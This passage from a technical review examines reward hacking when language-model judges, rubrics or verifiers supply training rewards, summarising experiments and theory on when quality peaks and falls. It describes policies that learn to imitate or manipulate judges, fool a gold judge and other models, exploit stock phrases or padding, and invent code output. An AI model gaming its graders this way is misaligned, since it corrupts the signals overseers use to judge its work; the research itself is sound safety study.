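On unseen problems, the policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's own 66.7%, peaked at 72.6% (averaged over three runs), and then declined while the reward kept rising. Training on true correctness raised accuracy to 77.3%, so training on the judge's reward achieved more than half of that improvement before accuracy began to fall.

The policy's answers increasingly included commentary that imitated the judge, while the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Because a generative verifier reads the policy's answer, training the policy can change how carefully the verifier checks, even though written reasoning is meant to make it more careful.

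Kenton and colleagues also found that the policy's ability to exploit the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. Using only a fifth of the training problems let the policy raise its reward faster, and lowered the reward on unseen problems much less than it did when the policy was trained on true correctness. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, whereas solving each question takes more specific skills.

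Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the 2022 design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained three policies with GRPO. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

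When models were trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the gold score peaked and then fell while the judges' own scores approached the maximum. Larger judges delayed the fall and produced higher peaks, as larger preference reward models had done in 2022. Neither adding a KL penalty nor giving a judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented the fall. These results are the best evidence that the same rise and fall occurs with judges that output their scores as tokens.

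### When the gold judge is fooled too

Liu and colleagues also trained judges to reason before scoring, using gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning as examples. The gold scores of policies trained against these judges rose throughout training, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read roughly 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it consistently manipulated the gold judge instead of doing what users asked, so the rising gold score was not evidence of rising quality.

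The same policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against an established model on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, so the manipulation worked on a model that had played no part in the training. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the examples from gpt-oss-120b, the gold score fell in the usual way. One possible explanation is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning picks up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the trained judge also fools the gold judge.

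Zhou found that errors can transfer between judges in mathematics too. After Qwen3-4B had trained on its own verdicts, the share of its wrong answers that Gemma-3-12B accepted rose from 76% to 92%. For Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 57% to 77%. Errors don't always transfer, however. In Wang's runs, Llama 3B rarely accepted the wrong answers that the Qwen 1.5B judge had accepted. When the gold score comes from another language model, someone still has to read the answers. For mathematics problems, the gold score can come from known answers instead.

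### A run with no fall

Some judges may be accurate enough for a short training run. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true score can be computed exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, and a program works out which features of the request determined the decision. The true score depends on how well the features cited in the explanation match the ones that determined the decision, and its maximum is 1.

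In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku identified which features each explanation cited, and its answers determined the reward. The true score rose from 0.731 to 0.865 in 150 steps. Two runs with an exact reward averaged 0.871, so the judge did no measurable harm. But identifying what an explanation cites is much easier than deciding whether an unaided solution is right, and in a longer run the model might have found judge errors to exploit.

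A hand-written checker did much worse on the same task. It rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision, and it did not penalise citing irrelevant features. The policy learned to cite almost every feature. In two runs, its true score ended at 0.667 and 0.639, below where it started, while its reward was close to the maximum. These are scores at the end of training, so they don't show whether quality rose before it fell.

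### Why quality rises in some runs and not in others

The gold score can rise only if the policy can improve in the time available and the judge ranks answers well enough that real improvement earns a higher reward. Kenton and colleagues' policy gained over 10 points when rewarded for true correctness, about twice as much as Wang's larger policy. Their judge could also reason at length, whereas Wang's judges answered in one word.

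The judges' rankings also differed in quality. In Arunkumar and colleagues' tests on pairs of explanations, Claude Haiku ranked the worse one higher 9% of the time. Wang's judges scored a wrong answer above a correct one between 12% and 32% of the time. These figures come from different tasks, and the experiments also differ in model size, training method and length, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

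### Does the judge or the gap set the pace?

Wang mainly asked what determines how fast and how far a policy exploits its judge. According to the gap account, exploitation depends on the difference in capability between judge and policy. Kenton and colleagues take this view, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". According to the judge account, it depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. If the gap account is correct, a judge that is safe for today's policy may become unsafe for a stronger one, even if it judges both policies' answers equally well at the start.

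To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang defines the fooled fraction

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts now and F₀ is the share it accepted before training. If a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers at first and 70% later, h is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The judge has moved halfway from its initial error rate to accepting everything.

The onset is the first step at which h reaches a chosen threshold and stays there for two successive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Wang measured the judge's ability before training by its AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

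| Judge | Policy | AUC | Onset at h = 0.3 (steps) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14.0 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49.4 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 18.7 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23.0 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 12.9 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17.2 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17.0 | 0.97 |
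| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 22.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 44.8 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34.4 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18.0 | 0.98 |

### Evidence from matched pairs

Wang calculates the capability gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy),

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The gap is 2.40 for the 0.5B policy with the Qwen 3B judge and 1.49 for the 1.5B policy with the Qwen 7B judge. On the gap account, the 3B judge should hold out at least as long, because it is further ahead of its policy. In fact, the 0.5B policy fooled it after 17 steps, while the 1.5B policy needed 45 steps to fool the 7B judge. The 3B judge's plateau was also twice as high.

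The result was similar when Wang measured onset by KL divergence. Runs with the 3B judge reached the threshold at 5 to 7 nats and runs with the 7B judge at 14 to 16, though only two of the four 7B runs had usable KL measurements. A second comparison, between the 0.5B policy with the Qwen 1.5B judge and the 1.5B policy with the Qwen 3B judge, also contradicted the gap account.

The gap account also implies that the larger policy should fool the same judge sooner than the smaller one does. At a threshold of 0.3, the larger policy took longer to fool the Qwen 3B and Llama 3B judges and about as long to fool the Qwen 7B judge. But at a threshold of 0.5, it fooled the 7B judge about twice as fast, as the gap account predicts. Under Wang's pre-registered rule, this difference counted as an effect of policy size. Wang sets it aside because it disappears at the lower threshold, and because 0.5 is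 just above the 7B judge's plateau, where small fluctuations decide when or whether a run crosses the threshold.

### How much the correlation shows

Across the 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between plateau and gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero.

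This favours the judge account of how far exploitation goes, but it doesn't rule out the gap account. The difference between the two correlations is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. AUC and the gap are also closely related, since for a given policy the gap is the logit of the AUC minus a constant. The 12 combinations share judges and policies, so these intervals are too narrow. For the onset, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

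AUC also doesn't explain much of the variation in plateaus. Llama 8B and OLMo 7B had nearly the same AUC on the smaller policy's answers, but their plateaus were 0.67 and 0.85. Within each model family that Wang tested at more than one size, the larger judge had the lower plateau, but plateaus varied widely among judges of similar size from different families. Wang also cites work in which more accurate mathematics verifiers were still hacked, especially after fine-tuning, and limits the AUC result to judges that have only been prompted.

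Liu and colleagues' results are another reason to be cautious about relying on accuracy measured before training. Their 14-billion-parameter judge, which used rubrics but no reasoning, scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, but the gold score fell during training. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that scored 85.9, the gold score kept rising, though partly because the policy had learned to deceive the gold judge.

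### The untested case

The gap account mainly concerns judges weaker than the policy, a case Wang barely tested. The only judge smaller than its policy was Qwen3 0.6B, which solved 58.5% of the test problems, compared with the policy's 61%. It also came from a different model family. The 1.5B policy fooled this judge about as soon as it fooled the Qwen 1.5B judge. This result doesn't support the gap account, but it is only weak evidence against it.

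Kenton and colleagues used a judge that the policy soon overtook. When they weakened it further, by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it faster. But they changed only the judge, which both lowered its ability and widened the gap between it and the policy, so both accounts predict this result. To separate the accounts, someone would have to train policies of very different strength against the same weak judge, after checking that the judge is equally accurate on each policy's initial answers.

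### Best-of-n with a verifier

Selecting among samples can also exploit a verifier. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K and used a trained verifier to choose among many solutions to each problem. The share of problems solved rose as the number of samples increased to about 400, or 5 nats by the usual formula, and then declined. This verifier was a forerunner of generative verifiers and produced a number instead of a written verdict.

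Zhou measured a more recent curve on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and also acted as the judge, while hidden tests determined whether each program worked. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points with a single program per problem and by 59 points with the best of 16. True success rose only from 27% to 29%.

This curve neither rises much nor falls, but it covers little optimisation, since best-of-16 moves the policy by at most 1.8 nats. The judge also had only two verdicts, accept or reject, so ties limited the effect of extra samples. A judge with finer scores, or a much larger n, might still produce a decline.

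The size of the gap depended on the judge and its prompt. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap at 16 samples was 38 points instead of 59. Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many programs under a strict prompt and accepted far too many under a lenient one. The programs were the same each time, so a formula fitted to one of these curves would reflect both the judge model and its prompt.

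## Does theory predict the same curve for these graders?

Theory predicts different curves depending on the grader and the optimisation method. With a yes-or-no verifier whose error rates are fixed, best-of-n raises accuracy to a ceiling, where it stays. With a rubric that has several possible scores, quality under best-of-n can rise, fall and then level off. Reinforcement learning can end far above or far below both, depending on whether the grader's errors are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

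### A yes-or-no verifier

Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly with probability p. A verifier accepts correct answers at rate τ (its true-positive rate) and wrong ones at rate f (its false-positive rate). A random answer is correct and passes with probability τp, and is wrong but passes with probability f(1 − p). The accuracy of accepted answers is therefore

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)),

which is higher than p whenever τ is higher than f.

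Suppose p = 0.3, τ = 0.8 and f = 0.27. These values don't come from a published experiment, but they are realistic. Wang's judges initially accepted 80% of correct answers and between 16% and 56% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, this verifier accepts 240 of the 300 correct ones and 189 of the 700 wrong ones, so the accuracy of accepted answers is 240/429, or about 0.56.

Best-of-n gets close to this ceiling after a few samples. Let s be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, here 0.429. The chance that it accepts at least one of n answers is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If the system picks at random among accepted answers and submits nothing when there are none, its success rate has an exact formula, which Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*:

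success rate = (τp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

In the example, the success rate rises from 0.24 at n = 1 to 0.50 at n = 4 and 0.56 at n = 16. A system that submits a rejected answer when none is accepted starts at 0.30 and reaches the same ceiling, and neither system gets worse as n grows.

Because all accepted answers tie, best-of-n can move the policy by at most ln(1/0.429), or 0.85 nats.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves an upper bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable win rate. One term in that bound grows with n because of reward hacking. The result covers correct-or-incorrect scoring, but a growing bound allows a decline without proving that one occurs, and there is no decline when error rates are fixed and τ is above f.

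### Do real verifiers have fixed error rates?

The success formula assumes that answers to a problem are independent and that the error rates are known for that problem. Using the same rates for a whole collection of problems is a much stronger assumption, and Iyengar gives evidence against it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly 27% of the time on average, but it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested. Some wrong answers are also much more convincing than others. On a 500-problem version of MATH, a third of wrong answers fool at least six of eight language-model judges.

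The formula rules out a peak in accuracy for a single problem, but averaging over different problems can produce one. On some problems, a judge may accept a common misconception more often than the right answer, so τ is below f and selection lowers accuracy. If accuracy falls slowly on those problems and rises quickly on the others, average accuracy rises and then falls.

Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling. The accuracy of accepted answers falls if the vote multiplies the false-positive rate by more than it multiplies the true-positive rate. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

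The predicted curve also depends on the choice of gold score. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers a user for whom a wrong answer is worse than no answer. In a mathematical model with parameters measured for Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems, the expected value peaked at three samples or fewer, even when sampling was free. One reason a peak can occur is that early samples settle the problems the language model can solve, so later acceptances come increasingly from problems it usually gets wrong.

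### A rubric with three possible scores

Now suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria, so an answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The figures below are again illustrative and do not come from a published source.

| Rubric score | Share of the starting policy's answers | Mean gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Answers with full marks are worse on average than answers with half marks. This could happen if padding is the easiest way to satisfy both criteria.

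Best-of-n returns an answer with a score of 0 only if all n answers score 0, which has probability 0.5ⁿ. The best score is 0.5 or lower with probability 0.9ⁿ. Best-of-n therefore returns half marks with probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ and full marks with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Multiplying these probabilities by the mean gold scores and adding them up gives

gold score = 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ.

Iyengar gives the general version of this calculation for the success rate when answers can tie. In the example, the scores are:

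| n | Mean rubric score | Mean gold score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 1.57 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.29 |

The term with 0.5ⁿ is the harm done by answers that score 0. It vanishes quickly, so the gold score rises at first. The term with 0.9ⁿ is the benefit of the good answers that get half marks. It vanishes more slowly, and the gold score later falls because this benefit is lost.

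The gold score levels off at 0.40, the average gold score of answers with full marks. Once best-of-n always returns such an answer, more samples have no effect. The formulas for preference reward models have no floor of this kind, and the gold score they predict keeps falling as optimisation increases. The floor here is slightly above the starting score of 0.38, but it would be below the start if full-mark answers had an average gold score of, say, 0.1.

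A rubric with 30 criteria has many more possible scores, and full marks may be rare. If only one answer in 100,000 gets them, best-of-n needs roughly 100,000 samples to approach the floor. Over a practical range of n, the curve could look much like that of a preference reward model.

The best-of-n calculation requires only independent samples from a fixed starting policy. Reinforcement learning doesn't keep the policy fixed, so it changes which answers get each score as well as how often each score occurs.

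### How many times can the curve turn?

The same reasoning extends to any number of scores. Let Q(u) be the average gold score at position u in the proxy ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the derivation of best-of-n's KL divergence, so

gold score = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Whether or Where?* to prove that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than Q. If quality never falls as the rank rises, extra samples never lower the gold score. If quality rises with rank and then falls, as in the rubric example, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak.

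*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) had stated a stronger result. Its theorem covers sampling methods in which more optimisation consistently shifts probability towards higher proxy scores. These include best-of-n and a variant that draws n from a Poisson distribution. According to the theorem, the gold curve has at most one turning point for any bounded gold score, so it could rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

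This claim is too broad, and an invented rubric with four scores is a counterexample. From the lowest score to the highest, the shares of answers are 0.5, 0.49, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and their gold scores are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. Best-of-n then has a gold score of 0.40 at n = 1, 0.58 at n = 8, 0.32 at n = 500 and 0.70 at n = 50,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion does hold when Q itself has at most one turn.

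For a rubric, the curve could plausibly turn only once if exploitative answers are concentrated near the top score. But it could turn more than once if padding earns half marks and another exploit earns full marks, with better answers scoring in between. Neither theorem covers GRPO, because GRPO can change the quality of the answers at a given score.

Gui and colleagues also looked for declines in real data. They used four trained reward models to score 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and to each problem in a GSM8K sample. When the reward model saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported decline. When one model saw only the answer, accuracy on the competition problems peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256, and the model's top-ranked 1% of answers were less accurate than the average answer. These tests support the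 theory for trained reward models but can't show how often rubric judges have the same fault.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

As n grows, best-of-n selects from a smaller and smaller group at the top of the grader's ranking. At n = 64, the selected answer has about an even chance of being in the top 1%. A grader can therefore rank most answers correctly and still select badly if it misranks the ones at the top.

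Zhang and colleagues prove a related result in *Chasing the Tail*, for a policy that makes the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. This policy multiplies the original probability of an answer with reward r by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. With λ = 0.2, the factor for an answer with a reward of 1 is 12 times the factor for one with a reward of 0.5. Mistakes in high rewards therefore affect the policy much more than mistakes in low ones.

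For their theorem, Zhang and colleagues assume that gold scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy only rearranges them. Each gold score always receives the same proxy score, and the proxy scores are also evenly spread. If g(u) is the gold score of an answer with proxy score u, the ideal policy's average gold score is

∫₀¹ g(u) · e^(u/λ) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/λ) du,

while its KL divergence depends only on λ.

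If the proxy ranks the worse half of answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half, the formula gives a gold score that rises from 0.50 to about 0.63 at 0.58 nats, then falls back towards 0.50 as the penalty weakens. If the proxy reverses the worse half instead, the gold score approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues likewise calculate that a proxy needs to rank only the top 10% of answers correctly for the policy to get close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence.

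Real rubrics don't meet these assumptions. Answers often tie, and a concise answer and a padded one of equal quality can get different scores. Policies exploit such score differences, which the theorem excludes. The theorem is a good reason to check a rubric on strong answers, but it can't predict how large the rubric's errors on them will be.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for the ideal policy that needs neither an even spread nor a fixed relation between the two scores:

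gain in gold score = covariance(gold score, e^(r/λ)) / average(e^(r/λ)).

Both quantities are calculated from the starting policy's answers, and the covariance measures how strongly the gold score and the weight rise together. In the three-score rubric example, this formula gives a peak gold score of 0.46, compared with 0.51 for best-of-n, and both curves level off at 0.40. The peak gold score therefore depends on the optimisation method even when the grader and the starting policy stay the same.

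Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the ideal policy's gain in proxy reward is λ times the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between it and the starting policy. They propose this to replace the older idea that the gain grows as √KL. The two agree for normally distributed rewards, but a reward with a maximum of 1 can't keep growing as √KL. In their experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-n nearly matched the ideal curve, while PPO and GRPO gained much less reward at the same KL divergence. Calculations for the ideal policy may therefore be a poor guide to real training.

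The shortfall from using a proxy instead of the gold score grows as the proxy's errors get larger and as the penalty weakens. A larger shortfall doesn't by itself mean that quality falls, because the best achievable gain also grows as the penalty weakens.

### Rare but extreme errors

Errors have a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any better than the starting policy, even under a KL penalty. With light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty lets the ideal policy reach arbitrarily high quality. The reward models measured in the paper seemed to have light tails.

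Gui and colleagues work out the corresponding limits for best-of-n. They assume the proxy score equals the gold score plus an error, and the gold score has a fixed minimum and maximum. In the first three rows below, the error is independent of quality.

| Error in the proxy score | Gold score as n grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the maximum |
| Laplace (large errors are more common than with normal errors) | Levels off below the maximum |
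| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the starting average |
| Normal, but with a spread that depends on quality | Approaches the quality level with the largest spread |

The difference comes from how strongly an extreme score suggests a good answer. With normal errors, an extreme error becomes far less likely if it is even slightly larger, so a good answer with a smaller error explains the score better than a worse answer with a larger one. With heavy-tailed errors, the larger error is almost as likely, so the score gives hardly any information about quality.

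A test with a limited number of samples can miss the gold score's eventual return to its starting average. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the gold score had clearly declined by n = 512 under most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, but it was still rising under the mildest one.

Rubric scores and "Yes" probabilities can't exceed 1, so their errors are bounded and the proxy reward can't grow indefinitely. But best-of-n depends only on how answers are ranked, so the cap doesn't protect it. For example, Wang's reward ranks answers in the same order as the difference between the raw scores for "Yes" and "No", which has no cap and could have heavy-tailed errors. A coarse rubric gives many answers the same score, so the ranking can't separate them, and as n grows, the expected quality of the chosen answer again approaches the average quality of answers with full marks.

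The last row of the table may be more relevant to prompted judges, because it covers judges that are more erratic on weak answers. If the spread is largest for the worst answers, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking an answer at random as n grows. In one simulation with this kind of decline, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good average accuracy does not rule out a severe failure at high n.

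### What changes when the policy learns

Reinforcement learning can exceed the 0.56 ceiling in the first example if the verifier makes fresh random errors on every answer, because training can then repeat the selection. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by τ/f, or about 3, so accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.56, then 0.79, then 0.92.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same conclusion for GRPO. In their model, the share w of wrong answers changes at the rate

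dw/dt = −η × (τ − f)/σ × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever τ is above f, w falls towards zero and accuracy approaches 1. When τ is below f, accuracy falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificially random errors, and accuracy changed from rising to falling near τ = f, as predicted.

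Real judges tend to make the same mistake on similar answers. If the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers, a second round of selection removes none of them, and the accuracy ceiling stays at 0.56. Training can also push accuracy far below the ceiling by making common a rare kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers contains a stock phrase, and every such answer is wrong but passes. Best-of-n returns one of these answers about 0.2% of the time. A trained policy that always uses the phrase earns the maximum reward with zero accuracy, at a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting policy. The policy at 0.85 nats with an accuracy of 0.56 earns the same reward, so the reward alone gives no reason to prefer the more accurate policy.

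The ideal policy in *Chasing the Tail* keeps answers with equal rewards in their original proportions, but training by small updates may not. A single phrase that earns reward on every problem is easier to learn than a separate solution to each one. The phrase also earns more reward on average if the verifier always accepts it but accepts only 80% of correct solutions. In the model of Rad and colleagues, GRPO favours whichever kind of correct answer was most common at the start, so a rare pattern needs some advantage like these to take over.

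Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested patterned errors directly. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The reward came from an exact checker to which they added errors. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker also accepted answers close to the correct one, it accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off lower.

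When the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word, the effect varied greatly with the word. With "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word but still did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off. With "python", it learned to write code and invent the output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. The checker's errors were deliberately simple, so these runs show what can happen, but not how often it happens with a language-model judge.

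### When does reward rise while accuracy falls?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) Let a be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, accuracy is a(1 − q). It falls during training whenever

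a × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of a).

For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 40% to 60%, accuracy falls from 30% to 24%.

Two effects determine whether q grows. First, wrong answers that pass contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so they reinforce themselves more strongly as they become common. Second, the update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones can make accepted wrong answers more likely still, or it can work against them. Which of these happens depends on what the kinds of answer have in common, which τ and f don't measure. It can also change during training, so the condition gives the direction of the curve at one moment but doesn't predict where it will peak.

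Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and that updates are very small and exact. A prompted judge can be a fixed model, but Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric judges marked some criteria as unmet when answers had met them, and GRPO estimates its updates from small groups of answers.

Under the same assumptions, Moya and colleagues prove that the training record, which includes every prompt, answer, verdict and update, cannot show whether accepted answers are wrong. If the verifier would give the same verdicts whether all accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, training would produce the same record in both cases, and no analysis of it could tell them apart. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. The proofs treat every assignment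 of correctness consistent with the verdicts as possible, so they no longer apply once a developer has independent labels for some of the accepted answers.

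## Do the published curves follow the preference-model formula?

The published curves for rubric rewards can neither confirm the formula nor rule it out, because they plot quality against training steps, while the formula uses KL divergence. Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* all report gold scores by step. Wang recorded KL divergence for verifier rewards, but accuracy in those runs never detectably rose, so there was no peak to compare with a formula's prediction. One can still test the formulas from Gao and colleagues indirectly, by assuming how KL divergence grew during a run and checking whether either formula then gives the right shape, but the result depends mostly on the assumption.

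### The formulas as shares of the peak gain

Let u be the policy's distance d (the square root of KL divergence) divided by the distance at which the gold score peaks. The reinforcement learning formula, rescaled as earlier, gives u(1 − ln u) as a share of the peak gain. The best-of-n formula gives u(2 − u), because substituting d = uα/(2β) into d(α − βd) yields u(2 − u) times the peak height, α²/(4β).

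| Distance relative to the peak (u) | Reinforcement learning formula | Best-of-n formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.72 | 0% | −195% |

Near the peak, the reinforcement learning formula is close to 1 − (u − 1)²/2 and the best-of-n formula is exactly 1 − (u − 1)². Both are parabolas, and the reinforcement learning one is about 1.4 times as wide. If the true distances are unknown, stretching the horizontal axis can make the two curves nearly coincide, and they separate clearly only well past the peak.

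### A test on one medical run

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge is a good test case because they report its HealthBench score every 50 steps from the start to step 450, including the peak at step 200.

If every update moves the policy by the same amount in the same direction, the distance d grows in proportion to the number of steps, and KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps. If the directions are unrelated, as in a random walk, d grows with the square root of the number of steps, and KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of steps. The table compares the observed share of the peak gain with the share predicted under each of these simple assumptions, with the peak placed at step 200.

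| Step | Observed | Reinforcement learning formula, d ∝ steps | Reinforcement learning formula, d ∝ √steps | Best-of-n formula, d ∝ √steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 60% | 85% | 75% |
| 100 | 51% | 85% | 95% | 91% |
| 150 | 78% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 250 | 98% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 300 | 87% | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| 350 | 90% | 77% | 95% | 90% |
| 400 | 84% | 61% | 92% | 83% |
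| 450 | 81% | 43% | 89% | 75% |

By step 450, the policy had lost 19% of its peak gain. The reinforcement learning formula predicts a loss of 57% under one assumption and 11% under the other, so it can overestimate or underestimate the loss. After the peak, the best-of-n formula with d ∝ √steps comes closest, although the training did not use best-of-n. Before the peak, all three predictions rise much too fast.

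The reinforcement learning formula gives a 19% loss only if KL divergence at step 450 is 2.8 times its value at step 200. The best-of-n formula requires a ratio of 2.1. The score alone cannot provide evidence against either formula, but measuring KL divergence at those two checkpoints could provide evidence against one or both.

This limitation applies to any curve with a single peak. Each formula rises through every value from 0% to 100% of its peak, then falls through every value below 100%. Without measured KL divergence, one can therefore choose a distance for each checkpoint that makes either formula fit such a curve perfectly.

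### How fragile the comparison is

The predicted loss also depends on where the peak is. The measured score peaked at step 200, but the score at step 250 was only 0.002 lower. If the true peak was at step 250, the reinforcement learning formula with d ∝ steps predicts a loss of 26% by step 450 instead of 57%, which is not far from the observed 19%. The panel of frontier models gave this run almost identical scores at steps 250 and 350, so its scores don't establish where the peak is.

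Differences of this size are within the noise. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the strong-judge run on HealthBench twice, at different checkpoints. One evaluation gave 0.303 at step 200 and 0.307 at step 250, while the other gave 0.293 at step 225. The choice of prompts may explain part of this discrepancy, which is about two-thirds as large as the whole decline in the weak-judge run.

In the strong-judge run, the HealthBench score was highest at step 350. With the peak placed there, the best-of-n formula with d ∝ steps matches every checkpoint to within about 5% of the peak gain. The same combination fails badly in the weak-judge run, where it predicts that the whole gain disappears by step 400. The two runs' settings differed only in the judge, so unless the judge greatly changed how fast the policy moved, the close fit in the strong-judge run is probably a coincidence.

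Yang and colleagues' steeper science curve rules out the combination of the reinforcement learning formula and d growing with the square root of steps. Their largest policy scored 67.5% near step 200 and about 46% at step 600. Under this combination, u was 1.73 at the end, and the predicted loss is 22% of the peak gain. A fall of 21.5 points would then require a peak gain of 98 points, which is impossible for a score that peaked at 67.5%.

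If d grew in proportion to steps instead, the same formula predicts a final score below the starting one. The prediction would match the observed fall if the starting score were about 51%. That is plausible, since *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports 55.9 for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark, although with a different judge. The science run is therefore compatible with this combination of the formula and d growing in proportion to steps, which overstated the medical decline. However, the length limit on answers may have made the fall larger.

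When quality falls from the start, there is no visible peak gain to divide by. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness had dropped by 20 points by the first checkpoint, at step 50. The reinforcement learning formula can still fit such a curve. With α = −2β, it peaks at d = 0.05 (a KL divergence of 0.002 nats) and then declines. No experiment could detect a peak so close to the start, so a good fit would not be evidence that quality ever rose.

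### How KL divergence grows with training steps

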